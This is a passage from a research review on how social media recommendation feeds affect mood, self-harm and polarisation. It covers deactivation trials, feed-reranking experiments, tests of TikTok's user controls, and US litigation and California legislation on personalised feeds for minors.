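|---|---|---|
| The feed harms the viewer | Mood changes | Choice of content stays the same |
| Unhappy viewers seek such content | Mood stays the same | Choice of content changes |
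| Both feed each other | Mood changes | Choice of content changes |
| Something else causes both | Mood stays the same | Choice of content stays the same |

A survey taken at one moment changes neither what people are exposed to nor how they feel, so it can't separate the possible explanations for a link between them. Surveys that follow the same people over time at least show which came first. But a girl may have begun to feel worse just before the first survey, for reasons nobody recorded.

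Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, ran a large randomised trial and compared its results with the estimates they would have reached from the same data without random assignment. Comparing heavy with light users gave biased estimates, and so did following the same people over time. The direction of the bias was unpredictable, and some estimates had the wrong sign. The trial concerned time on a platform rather than exposure to particular content, but it is a good reason to give experiments more weight than observational studies.

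### Negative web pages and mood

*Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health* (Kelly and Sharot, 2024) reports a set of experiments testing whether negative content worsens mood and whether low mood leads people to negative content. The researchers first had 287 adults browse the web for 20 minutes a day over five days, and another 447 for 30 minutes on one day. They scored the text of each page for negative language. People who read more negative pages reported more psychiatric symptoms, though the correlations were weak (0.13 and 0.14). Those in a worse mood before a session read more negative pages during it, and those who read more negative pages felt worse afterwards.

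The researchers then assigned 55 people to read two very negative pages and 47 to read two neutral ones. The negative pages lowered mood considerably, with a standardised coefficient of −0.50. Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes. The people who had read the negative pages chose more negative ones than the others, by 0.44 standard deviations.

The first result is good evidence that reading can lower mood for a few minutes. The second is weaker evidence that low mood changes what people choose, because the researchers altered mood only by giving people pages to read. Someone who has just read about a murder may look it up out of interest, whatever their mood. The study also covered text that adults found for themselves, not videos that a feed supplied. Kelly and Sharot suggest that recommendation algorithms might strengthen the loop, but they did not test any algorithms.

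### Self-harm images

Researchers could not ethically fill a teenager's feed with images of self-harm, so much of the evidence comes from surveys. Arendt, Scherr and Romer questioned 729 Americans aged 18 to 29 in May 2018 and again a month later. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Self-harm Images on Instagram Associated with Subsequent Self-harm in Viewers* (2019), 43 per cent had seen a post of self-harm on Instagram, and 80 per cent of those said they had come across it by accident. People who had seen such posts by the first survey were more likely to report harming themselves at the second, even after the researchers allowed for earlier self-harm. They also reported more suicidal thoughts.

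This rules out the simplest form of the second explanation, in which a history of self-harm accounts for both the viewing and the later injury, but some people may already have been getting worse in May. The participants came from gaming websites, more than 80 per cent were female, and they knew that the survey was partly about suicide, so the percentages may not apply to young adults in general.

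Hamilton, Untawale and colleagues (2025) shortened the interval between measurements by tracking adolescents' exposure every week in *Self-Harm Content on Social Media and Proximal Risk for Self-Injurious Thoughts*. According to the summary in *Emotional Responses to Social Media and Non‐Suicidal Self‐Injury Among Adolescents* (2026), exposure was associated with urges to self-injure and with self-injury itself. The association may not be causal, because a bad week could lead a teenager both to self-harm content and to self-injury.

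A study at the Medical University of Vienna suggests how viewing self-harm images and the urge to self-harm might reinforce each other. The International's *Social Media Self-Harm Images Affect Vulnerable Teens* reports that adolescents with a history of self-injury looked at self-harm images sooner and more than at other material, and that the images strengthened their urge to hurt themselves. A feed that counts viewing time would be more likely to show another such image after that longer look.

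Some surveys ask people how the content affected them, and the results vary widely. In *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?* (2026), a national survey by Robinson and colleagues, 16.9 per cent of respondents who had ever self-harmed said they had done so because of something they saw online. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* (2026), 76.8 per cent of those with a history of self-harm said that such content had led them to harm themselves more severely. Nearly everyone in the second survey had that history, and the questions differed. Both figures also depend on people correctly judging the cause of their own behaviour, so neither is a safe estimate for teenagers in general. A more informative finding is that 52.8 per cent of respondents in the second survey said the effect on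 them depended on how they felt at the time.

*Viewing self‐harm images on the internet and social media* (Susi, 2023) reviewed 15 studies. All of them found harmful effects, and nine also found protective effects.

Few of these studies report how much of the content came from recommendations. In *Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content* (2026), Bear, Soneson and colleagues surveyed pupils aged 11 to 18 at 49 English schools and colleges. Of the 28,797 who answered, 34.5 per cent had come across self-harm content in the past month, and two-thirds of those who explained how they had found it said it had been suggested in their feed. These pupils made up between a fifth and a quarter of all respondents. Only 7.5 per cent of the exposed pupils had searched for the content.

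Pupils who searched for self-harm content were the most depressed, as would be expected if unhappy teenagers seek it out. Each standard deviation increase in depression score was associated with 2.30 times the odds of having found the content only by searching, compared with having seen none. But the odds of having seen it only unintentionally also rose, by a factor of 1.53. The content may have lowered these pupils' mood, their feeds may have responded to other sad videos they had watched, or unhappy pupils may notice and remember such posts more. Bear and colleagues say their data can't show whether exposure leads to depression or depression leads to exposure. They also did not ask whether the posts encouraged self-harm or described recovery from it.

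### Body image, violence and hatred

Among the studies of body image that Allcott and colleagues cite, Engeln and colleagues found in 2020 that Instagram made college women compare their appearance with others' more than Facebook did, and left them less satisfied with their bodies. Thai and colleagues found in 2023 that reducing social media use made distressed young people feel better about their appearance and weight. Both findings suggest that Meta's correlation is not entirely due to unhappy teenagers choosing such posts. But both studies concern whole platforms, which include friends' photographs as well as recommended videos.

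The experiments on hateful and abusive posts described earlier did not show lasting harm to readers. Twitter's ranking made people angrier as they read, and X's ranking changed some users' opinions, but neither effect is necessarily harmful. Surveying only readers also leaves out the people whom hateful posts attack, who may suffer most from what those readers go on to do.

Violent material may affect mood more directly. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) cites research linking media coverage of the Boston Marathon bombings with acute stress. But news coverage of one event differs considerably from a feed that repeatedly shows knife fights to a thirteen-year-old.

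### Leaving Facebook or Instagram for six weeks

The largest randomised trials test the broader question of whether people feel better when they stop using a platform altogether. Allcott and colleagues ran theirs before the 2020 American election, as part of the same project with Meta that tested chronological feeds. They recruited adults who used Facebook or Instagram for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give it up for $25 a week. They randomly chose 27 per cent to stay off for six weeks, while the rest stayed off for only the first week. Everyone therefore knew they were in a study about quitting, and the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

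Afterwards, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The researchers combined the answers into an index of emotional state:

| Effect of the extra five weeks | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the final survey | 17,802 | 13,480 |
| Time on that app per day | −37 minutes | −20 minutes |
| Time on all phone apps per day | −9 minutes | no clear change |
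| Emotional state, in standard deviations | +0.060 | +0.041 |

These improvements are small. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, they are equivalent to 3.8 per cent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, according to a review that the researchers cite. Seven earlier and much smaller trials of giving up social media for at least a week had a weighted average effect of 0.11.

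The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) stressed that the Instagram result was not statistically significant after adjustment, which is correct by the rule the researchers had set in advance. They adjusted for testing 61 outcomes, most of them political, which raised the figure used to judge significance from 0.016 to 0.14, well above their threshold of 0.05. The adjustment guards against mistaking chance for an effect, but a result that is not significant does not show that quitting Instagram has no effect. The Facebook result remained comfortably significant after adjustment.

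When the researchers divided the samples by age and sex, the largest Instagram effect was 0.111 standard deviations, among women aged 18 to 24. On Facebook, people over 35 benefited most. The result for young women fits the widespread worry about Instagram, but the researchers had not registered this comparison beforehand, and the differences among the four Instagram groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

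Less than 1 per cent of the people Meta invited completed the study, and nobody under 18 took part. The election may also have affected the results, though people who were more politically active did not benefit significantly more.

### Why these trials do not test recommendations

Someone who leaves Instagram stops seeing advertisements, comments and her friends' photographs as well as recommended posts. If she then feels better, the absence of any of these could be the reason. If she feels no different, avoiding harmful videos may have helped her as much as losing contact with her friends hurt her.

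People who leave Instagram may still see the videos elsewhere. In the trial, they spent all the time they saved on other apps, including TikTok and YouTube. Suppose a young woman replaces 20 minutes a day of Instagram with 20 minutes of TikTok, and a tenth of her time on each is spent on videos about dieting. She sees as much about dieting as before, so the trial would find no effect even if every one of those videos hurt her. The trial also took place in 2020, before Instagram's feed became mostly short videos from strangers.

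Time spent online is a poor guide to a teenager's risk. In *Social media use and prospective suicidal thoughts and behaviors among adolescents*, Hamilton, Biernesser and colleagues followed 100 adolescents through their first month of intensive treatment for depression and suicidality. Those who used social media less, particularly for messaging, were at greater risk, and withdrawing from friends may have been part of their illness. Jessica Hamilton, who led the study, told ACAMH, a British child mental-health association, that what teenagers experience online, such as bullying or self-harm content, often matters more than their screen time.

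To test whether recommendations cause harm, researchers would have to keep the app and the time spent on it as similar as possible and change only the mix of videos. TikTok's test of its dispersion system, which had a control group, came close to that design.

### Haidt and Twenge against their critics

The trials are now evidence in a larger dispute about why American teenagers' mental health has declined. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge attribute much of the decline since about 2012 to the spread of smartphones and social media. At its strongest, their case rests on several arguments rather than a single correlation. They argue that teenagers' greater willingness to talk about their feelings can't fully explain the rise in reported distress, because suicide and self-harm rates have risen too. Twenge has examined 13 other explanations and rejected them all. Haidt and Twenge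 also argue that averages hide a greater effect on girls, and that a teenager who stays off social media is still harmed if all her friends have moved their social lives there.

The psychologist Candice Odgers and other critics reply that a cause large enough to explain a national decline should have large effects in studies. In trials, people who quit social media feel only slightly better, and the correlations between use and poor mental health are also small. They conclude that something else must explain most of the decline. Unhappy teenagers may also use social media differently, in which case even the small correlations would exaggerate the harm. National trends are weak evidence of cause, because many things changed in the same years. Suicide among teenagers began to rise around 2008, somewhat before the period that Haidt and Twenge emphasise.

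Felton argues that the trials are a poor test of Haidt and Twenge's hypothesis, even if everyone agrees the effects are small. The trials measure the effects of quitting for a few weeks, whereas the hypothesis concerns joining and then staying for years. A girl who has learned to compare herself with influencers may keep doing it long after she deletes the app. The trials also change one person's behaviour while her friends carry on as before, but the hypothesis is about what happens when nearly everyone joins.

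To define that last difference, Felton compares two effects on the same person:

effect of quitting alone = her score if only she quits − her score if nobody quits

effect of everyone quitting = her score if everyone quits − her score if nobody quits

Suppose a girl scores 10 on a depression scale. Her own social media use accounts for 1 point and her schoolmates' use for 3, because they show her posts, pass on their anxieties and rarely meet in person. Her score would fall to 9 if she quit alone and to 6 if the whole school quit. An ordinary trial, in which individuals quit alone, would find only the 1-point effect, which critics would call small.

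The logic is sound, but it only removes an objection and is not evidence that the larger effect exists. Felton does not endorse the hypothesis as a whole and thinks economic causes are also plausible. The best test would assign whole schools or social groups to quit together. Felton cites one such trial, by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani (2026), which found suggestive evidence of larger effects per person, although only about a third of the other group members complied.

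Facebook opened to American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005, so students joined for the first time and largely together. Allcott and colleagues report that Braghieri, Levy and Makarin estimated that this rollout worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. That is larger than the effect of quitting Facebook in 2020, but not several times larger. Facebook had no news feed then, so a ranked feed did not cause the harm.

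The sixth premise could be true whichever side is right. Recommended videos could seriously hurt some teenagers without explaining a national trend, and social media could have caused the trend by displacing sleep and friendship, whatever the videos were about. Felton's point about friends is also a weaker defence when the claim is about recommended content. If a girl watches dieting videos alone at night, most of the harm should come through her own feed, and a trial that changed only her feed should detect it. The point about duration still applies, because a few weeks of better recommendations may not undo years of the old ones.

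### Averages and a vulnerable minority

As in the YouTube studies, a small average could hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose that quitting Facebook improves the emotional state of one user in a hundred by a full standard deviation and does nothing for the rest. The average improvement would be 0.01 standard deviations, which even Allcott and colleagues' trial could not have detected, because its margin of error was about 0.03 either way. Given that margin, the average effect of quitting probably lies between 0.03 and 0.09.

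There is some reason to expect such a minority. *Navigating the Algorithm* (2026), a review of research on adolescents, describes a study of teenagers who self-injure. Upsetting events on social media were more strongly linked to their stress and urge to hurt themselves than upsetting events offline were. The Vienna study also looked at teenagers with a history of self-injury.

But if one user in ten improved by a full standard deviation after quitting, the average improvement would be at least 0.10 standard deviations, slightly above the likely range, unless quitting made other people feel worse. The trial is therefore evidence against severe harm to a tenth of the adults it represents, but it provides almost no evidence on whether one in a hundred is severely harmed.

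The claim that exposure harms vulnerable people becomes impossible to test if its defenders respond to every null result by proposing a smaller vulnerable group. Researchers therefore have to say beforehand who is vulnerable and how large an effect they expect. An earlier trial had found that quitting Facebook helped people more if they were unhappy to begin with. Researchers looked for this difference in the much larger 2020 trial and did not find a significant one. That is evidence against the claim that unhappy people are more vulnerable, but not evidence about fourteen-year-olds who have self-harmed, because the trial included none.

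A claim about those fourteen-year-olds needs its own test. Researchers could recruit teenagers with a history of self-harm, remove self-harm content from the feeds of a randomly chosen half, and ask all of them about their urges every week, with clinical support and a rule for stopping early. If a trial large enough to detect a worthwhile benefit found none over several months, researchers should become less confident that the content was harming this group, rather than look for a still narrower group.

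## Changes to ranking, user controls and the law

Changing a feed's ranking to reduce harmful content also tests whether the original ranking was guiding users toward it. For a long time only platforms could run such tests, but researchers can now reorder a live feed in the browser or build their own feed.

### Moving hostile posts on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. The researchers used a browser extension that, according to the science news service EurekAlert!, works much like an ad blocker, so they did not need the company's permission.

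Each time a participant loaded the For You feed, X sent the browser a batch of 35 items, five of them advertisements. Piccardi and colleagues' extension intercepted the batch before it appeared. One model identified the political posts, and a language model checked them for antidemocratic attitudes and hostility towards the other party. The extension then moved such posts up or down, depending on the participant's group. "We didn't remove anything," researcher Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University. The effect therefore depended on how far people scrolled. If a hostile post moved from third place to twenty-fifth, someone who read ten posts would miss it, but someone who read all thirty would still see it.

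The researchers measured feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower became about 2 points warmer on average, and those whose feeds ranked them higher became about 2 points cooler. These changes are small, but they followed ten days of reordering, and both were in the direction the researchers hypothesised.

This experiment found an effect on dislike of the other party, whereas three months of a chronological feed on Facebook had shown none. Piccardi and colleagues changed the position of one kind of post, but the switch to a chronological feed changed many things at once. It cut uncivil posts but raised the share from untrustworthy sources, and the two may have offset each other. Uncivil posts also made up only about 3 per cent of Facebook users' feeds to begin with, so there was less to remove. Ten days is too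 short to show whether the change in feeling lasts, though, and slightly warmer feelings towards opponents may not change how people vote or treat each other.

### A feed that limits extreme posters

A browser extension can only reorder what a platform has already selected. Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, lets outsiders write the whole ranking system. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* describes an experiment that William Brady and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, they randomly assigned 2,000 American Bluesky users, all Democrats or Republicans, to one of three feeds:

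- The engagement feed put first the posts that it predicted would draw the most engagement, in imitation of X and Meta.
- The chronological feed put the newest posts first.
- The "diversified extremity" feed lowered the rank of people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely.

The engagement feed showed roughly 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. If 20 of every 100 posts in a chronological feed expressed outrage, the engagement feed would have had about 27 such posts before the vote and 36 afterwards. The researchers wrote the ranking themselves, so an undisclosed rule can't explain the increase, as it always could in a study of X or Facebook. But their engagement feed is an imitation, and the increases on real platforms may be different.

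People with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts, which the researchers had not expected. The engagement feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared, although people who underestimate others' disapproval might feel freer to post abuse.

The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic and outraged posts compared with the engagement feed, and its users judged the norms more accurately. After the election, they also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. Brady takes this as evidence that a cleaner feed need not be a worse experience.

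A company may look at time spent before enjoyment. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, people spent slightly less time on Facebook and YouTube, and a more pleasant feed can still reduce the time people spend on it. Bluesky's users also lean left and had chosen a network that has little in common with TikTok. The diversified feed combined three changes, so the comparison does not show which of them mattered. That is a practical question for a platform, because limiting people who post constantly requires only a count of their posts, whereas the other two changes require software that can judge what a post says.

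### Language models that rerank YouTube

Such software is now easy to obtain, since anyone can ask a language model to reorder a list of videos. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model is instructed only to match the viewer's tastes.

The researchers used the YouTube histories of American adults from 2021 and 2022. Bots had replayed these histories and recorded the 30 videos recommended in the sidebar after each video. The researchers built 9,848 short sessions from this data, each with ten watched videos and the 30 recommendations that followed. Three language models then reordered the 30 recommendations: GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, and Qwen3.8, whose weights anyone can download. In one prompt, the researchers told the models only to match the viewer's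 history well. In another, they also told them to broaden the range of topics and views and to demote conspiratorial or extreme political videos, which they call problematic. For comparison, they ranked the videos by similarity to the history, without a language model.

They scored each order by the chance that a problematic video stands above a randomly chosen other video in the same list. A score of 0.5 means that the order neither favours such videos nor holds them back. They used the same kind of score for relevance, meaning the chance that the recommendation most similar to what the person watched next stands above another. They also calculated how much of the top five was problematic, with more weight on the higher places. The weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66, which add up to 4.10, so one problematic video contributes 1/4.10, or 0.24, in first place and 0.16 in fifth. The results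 for viewers with conservative histories were:

| Order of the 30 videos | Problematic video ranked above another | Weighted problematic share of the top five | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Similarity to the history | 0.68 | not given | 0.69 |
| Language model, match the history | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.27 to 0.35 | 0.58 to 0.63 |
| Language model, match, broaden and demote | 0.24 to 0.43 | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.51 to 0.55 |

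Plain personalisation therefore made exposure worse with two of the three models for people whose histories already contained such material. The third, GPT-5.6 Sol, barely differed from YouTube. It also refused 590 of 600 requests when another prompt explicitly asked for partisan videos, so its safeguards may have restrained it here too, although the researchers could not observe this. Switching models could change what a platform's users see even if the instructions stayed the same.

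Simple similarity produced the highest score for problematic videos, so the cause is close matching to a person's history, whatever software does the matching. This is an example of the third premise, and it supports the finding from Hosseinmardi's earlier bot study that YouTube's current system recommends milder videos than its heaviest partisan viewers choose.

The researchers created fictional viewers who had watched only moderately conservative videos on one topic, then offered them videos on that topic from across the political spectrum. For immigration and elections, every method ranked strongly conservative videos above the moderately conservative ones that best matched the viewer's history. For abortion, the moderately conservative videos ranked higher. A system designed only to match someone's tastes can therefore escalate to more partisan videos than the person has watched, though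 it doesn't always do so, and a strongly conservative video isn't necessarily harmful.

The results from the second prompt show how much the objective matters. The same models, ranking the same 30 videos, put far fewer problematic ones near the top. Their rankings lost most of the relevance they had gained, but were still no worse than YouTube's. YouTube's low relevance score is a little misleading, because the company does not try to recommend videos that resemble the next one watched. In the few sessions where the next video watched was in the sidebar, YouTube ranked it well above chance.

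Nobody watched videos from these reordered lists, so the study measures only what people would have been offered. The labels are also rough. GPT-4o-mini decided which videos were problematic, and human judges agreed with only 62 per cent of its flags. The two main human judges often disagreed with each other. These problems matter more for the claim that a fifth of the videos in YouTube's top five were problematic than for comparisons between orders, since the same labels apply to every order.

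### Whether users can steer TikTok

Another remedy is to give users better ways to correct the ranking without changing the ranking itself. TikTok says its users already have direct control over their feeds, but the European Commission's preliminary view is that the controls work badly. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested these controls by cloning accounts.

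Kaplan and colleagues ran the TikTok app on simulated Android phones and recorded the messages it sent to the company's servers about what an account had watched. They then altered those messages and resent them as if they came from a new account, and the servers treated that account as though it had watched the same videos. In a check with cooking videos, the feeds of four cloned accounts were statistically indistinguishable from the original's. The researchers could therefore make several copies of one account's history and have each copy behave differently, which an ordinary sock-puppet audit can't do.

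The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic. Every run had three stages of 200 videos:

1. An account searched for the topic, watched 25 videos, then scrolled the For You feed, watching everything on the topic and skipping the rest.
2. Clones of that account rejected the topic. Some skipped its videos within two seconds. Others watched each one and then marked it "not interested".
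3. Half of the clones kept rejecting the topic, and the other half went back to watching it.

The first stage worked quickly. In the runs that the paper describes in detail, cooking and betting each made up 44.5 per cent of the feed, and fitness made up 38 per cent. On accounts that had shown no interest in these topics, cooking made up 8.5 per cent, and betting and fitness 1.5 per cent each.

A separate test with cooking clones gives the clearest picture of the second stage:

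| What the clone did with cooking videos | Cooking share of the next 200 videos |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then marked them "not interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure did not differ significantly from that of an account with no history. Across the 15 main runs, marking videos worked better than skipping them in ten and about equally well in the other five.

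This result complicates the Commission's explanation that TikTok gives viewing time priority over a user's stated wish. The clones in the bottom row watched the videos and then rejected them, and the rejection clearly counted for more than the viewing time. The button works, at least for cooking and over 200 videos. However, it is in the share menu or behind a long press on the screen, and many people may never find it.

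The third stage fits the Commission's other observation, that the effect wears off. In all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs, clones that resumed watching a topic they had been skipping got significantly more of it than clones that kept skipping. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, and it happened less often after "not interested". They point out that betting and fitness can be sensitive subjects, so for a person trying to give up gambling, a few lapses might bring the betting videos back.

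"Relapse" is a loaded word for it, though, because these accounts watched every video on the topic, and a feed that ignored this would fail people who had changed their minds. The comparison with accounts that kept skipping also can't show that TikTok remembered the old interest, because a new account that watched the same videos might have been shown just as many. The results do show that a rejection is one more signal to the system, which later viewing can outweigh. Someone who wants a lasting limit needs a setting that stays on until they switch it off.

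### The alleged placebo test

TikTok offers a stronger tool, "Algo Refresh", which is meant to reset a user's recommendations. On 7 October 2026 a court unsealed parts of New York's lawsuit against the company, which alleges that TikTok gave some people a version of the tool that did nothing. According to the Reuters report *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Jones, 2026), the state says that TikTok did this repeatedly in 2023 to thousands of users, including teenagers and children, and that these users believed they had reset their feeds.

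New York alleges that TikTok compared these users with others who got the working tool, to learn how it affected time on the app and advertising revenue. A product manager for digital well-being allegedly objected in an internal chat that the feature was about transparency and control. "A placebo group completely conflicts with that," the manager wrote. New York also alleges that even the working version changed the feed only temporarily, although TikTok told people it would reset the algorithm. The Commission has reached a similar preliminary view about refreshing the feed.

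TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations in court, and no court has ruled on them. A spokesperson said the company often tries out new features to learn how they work in practice, as most companies do.

A placebo can have a scientific purpose. People who press a reset button may feel better, or use the app differently for a while, just because they acted on the problem, and a dummy button would separate that effect from the effect of the new recommendations. But patients in a medical trial know that they may get a placebo, and if New York is right, these users did not. The case also differs from TikTok's test of dispersion, in which the company withheld a change that users had not asked for. People who try a reset usually want to get away from something in their feeds, and some who got the dummy button may have given up on a tool that would have helped.

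### Where the law puts the fault

A court can blame a harmful feed on the people who made the videos, the company that designed the feed or the user who kept watching. Section 230, a US statute, largely protects companies from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have focused on design. The companies reply that the complaints are really about the posts, or that users chose what to watch.

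The design argument has had some success. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who had used their apps since childhood, in a case about how the companies had built those apps. In September, Jones reports, TikTok settled the first state lawsuit due for trial, agreeing to pay Alabama up to $300 million and to change how the app works for teenagers there. More than two dozen states have sued TikTok. Meta also faces a recent New Mexico court order over harm to teenagers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

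These lawsuits do not resolve the scientific question of whether recommenders cause harm. A jury decides whether a company is responsible for one person's injuries, and an app's design includes notifications, endless scrolling and like counts as well as the recommender. A case can also be settled without establishing what caused the injuries.

The limits of Section 230 also remain unsettled. Meta appealed after a district court let claims by states, school districts and individual users go ahead. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains that the appeals court ruled on 10 August that it did not yet have jurisdiction. The court did not decide whether the statute covers harm from a feed's design, and the companies can't appeal again until the lower court case is over.

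### California's law on personalised feeds

California has gone further than any of these lawsuits by regulating the recommender itself. Its Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976), which became law in 2024, defines an "addictive feed" as one that selects or orders users' posts based on information associated with the user or the user's device. This definition covers nearly every feed described so far, regardless of its content or how long people watch.

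A company may not give such a feed to someone it knows to be a minor without a parent's consent. The company must also let parents limit the child's time on the feed, with one hour a day as the default, and set a feed that isn't personalised as the default. A minor may still see posts from creators they have asked to follow, and search results that the company does not tie to the user. From January 2027 companies will have to assess whether a user is a minor, so they can no longer rely on not knowing.

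NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, challenged the law first. In September 2025 a federal appeals court mostly rejected its case against the rules on feeds. Writing for the court in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Ryan Nelson (2025) placed feeds on a spectrum from those that express a platform's own message to those that reflect users' revealed preferences. Where a feed falls depends on how it works, so each company had to make its own case.

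Meta, TikTok and YouTube then did so, but on 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila allowed California to enforce the law for now. In the *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), he ruled that the companies were unlikely to show that the law violates their right to free speech, but added that further evidence might show that parts of it are unconstitutional. Later that month he refused to suspend the rules during the companies' appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

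In September, the companies asked the appeals court to block the law (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026). In its answer, filed on 6 October, California called personalised feeds "habit-forming, addictive" and said they cause many harms to children (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026). The appeal was still open at that point.

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second California law, an Age-Appropriate Design Code that stops social media companies from letting anyone under 16 use certain "addictive" features, as MLex's *California governor signs state's Age-Appropriate Design Code into law* (2026) reports. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged him to veto it. The group said the definition was so broad that it would in effect ban under-16s from social media, according to the local news site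 DanvilleSanRamon.

### Whether design can be separated from content

The companies' central objection is that a feed is speech. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform expresses itself when it decides which posts to remove or demote, much as a newspaper does when it decides what to print. The companies say that personalising a feed is also expression. They argue that people at each company choose the goals and write the rules, and that the company uses the resulting feed to tell users it thinks they will find these posts worthwhile. Each company also argued that moderation and personalisation are so intertwined that a law cannot restrict one without restricting the other.

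Davila disagreed on both points. He found that the companies work in two separable stages, first applying written standards to decide what may appear, then using data about each person to rank what is left. SB 976 does not affect the first stage. He also held that the second stage conveys no message of the company's own. A platform bans hate speech because it judges hate speech to be bad, but it shows someone cat videos because that person seems to like them, not because the company does. He wrote that the feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

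His account of the stages is broadly right but oversimplified, because platforms also demote posts during ranking. Facebook lowered the scores of posts it judged harmful, and X has begun to discount predicted replies to posts that bait people into replying. Still, even within a single score, a company could keep the penalties that apply to a post for everyone and drop the predictions about the individual user.

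They are harder to separate when a safeguard depends on the user's history. A dispersion system has to record that a girl has watched thirty videos about despair before it can hold back the next one. That count is information associated with the user, which SB 976 restricts. A feed without personalisation would need such a limit less, because her viewing would not cause it to fill up with one theme. But the safeguard uses the same data as the recommendations that create the danger, so the companies' point has some force here.

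The mirror is also an imperfect comparison, because feeds do more than reflect people's interests. When Pecher and colleagues' accounts showed equal interest in cooking and vaccines, TikTok gave them mostly cooking, and X's ranked feed changed some users' opinions. Davila only had to decide whether the companies were expressing something, and a feed can distort a person's interests without expressing a view. Outside the courtroom, though, the comparison suits the companies, because if a feed only reflects what people want, it is easier to blame the user for what appears in it.

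A deeper form of the objection is that if design is harmful only because of the posts it delivers, a law against the design indirectly punishes those posts. An endless, personalised stream of nursery rhymes does not hurt anyone in the way that a stream of self-harm videos does. To show the court what was at stake, California cited a girl who lost consciousness after a video of a "blackout challenge" reached her feed, Stanciuc reports, and that example depends on what the video showed.

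EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supported California in the case, replies that features that maximise engagement are "content-agnostic". SB 976 treats a feed of cat videos and a feed of self-harm videos alike, and the state does not choose which opinions a teenager may see. This is a good answer to the fear of censorship but a weaker one to the point about harm, because a rule that ignores content will also remove personalised feeds that benefit teenagers. The reply works best for autoplay and endless scrolling, because part of their alleged harm is lost sleep, which does not depend on what the videos are about.

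*California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) sets out the argument that the EFF made to the appeals court with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation. SB 976 makes young people get a parent's permission before a platform can recommend other people's speech to them, and the groups say this violates the teenagers' freedom of speech as well as the companies'. Davila had already rejected a version of this argument from the platforms, writing that the law removes nothing and that minors can still search for whatever they like.

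But searching is a poor substitute for recommendations when someone does not know what to look for. The people in Milton and colleagues' interviews valued TikTok because it brought them a community they had not sought, and a teenager who is afraid to ask a parent about depression or sexuality may be equally afraid to ask for consent to a feed that might mention it. However, many of the English pupils who had come across self-harm content said their feed had suggested it. Requiring users to search will reduce both kinds of discovery, and the legal argument about expression does not help to decide which matters more.

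### What would change without engagement signals

The European Union's proposed KIDS Act is narrower than SB 976. It would limit the engagement signals that platforms may use to choose what children see, whereas SB 976 restricts the use of nearly all personal data unless a parent agrees. The Commission has already told TikTok that it should stop using viewing time to select recommendations.

A limit of this kind would most directly reduce repetition. In the toy feedback loop, sad videos took over the feed only because the viewer finished slightly more of them than of other videos. A system that could not use completion rates would have left their share at 5 per cent. A teenager who presses like on sad videos or follows the people who make them would still get more, but liking and following are at least deliberate choices.

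Limiting what a system can learn from each child would do much less about unsought exposure. Eltaher and colleagues' passive accounts received harmful videos without having shown any preference. With less to learn from, the system would have to rely more on what is popular with other people, as it already does for new accounts. Platforms would need better moderation of what they show to everyone.

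In the Indian experiment that replaced a personalised feed with random posts, exposure to toxic posts fell mainly among the users who had been seeing the most of them, and people used the platform much less. If teenagers respond similarly, these laws will mainly benefit a minority with very concentrated feeds, and many of the others will notice only that the app is duller. Some will ask their parents for permission to restore the old feed, which parents in California can give.
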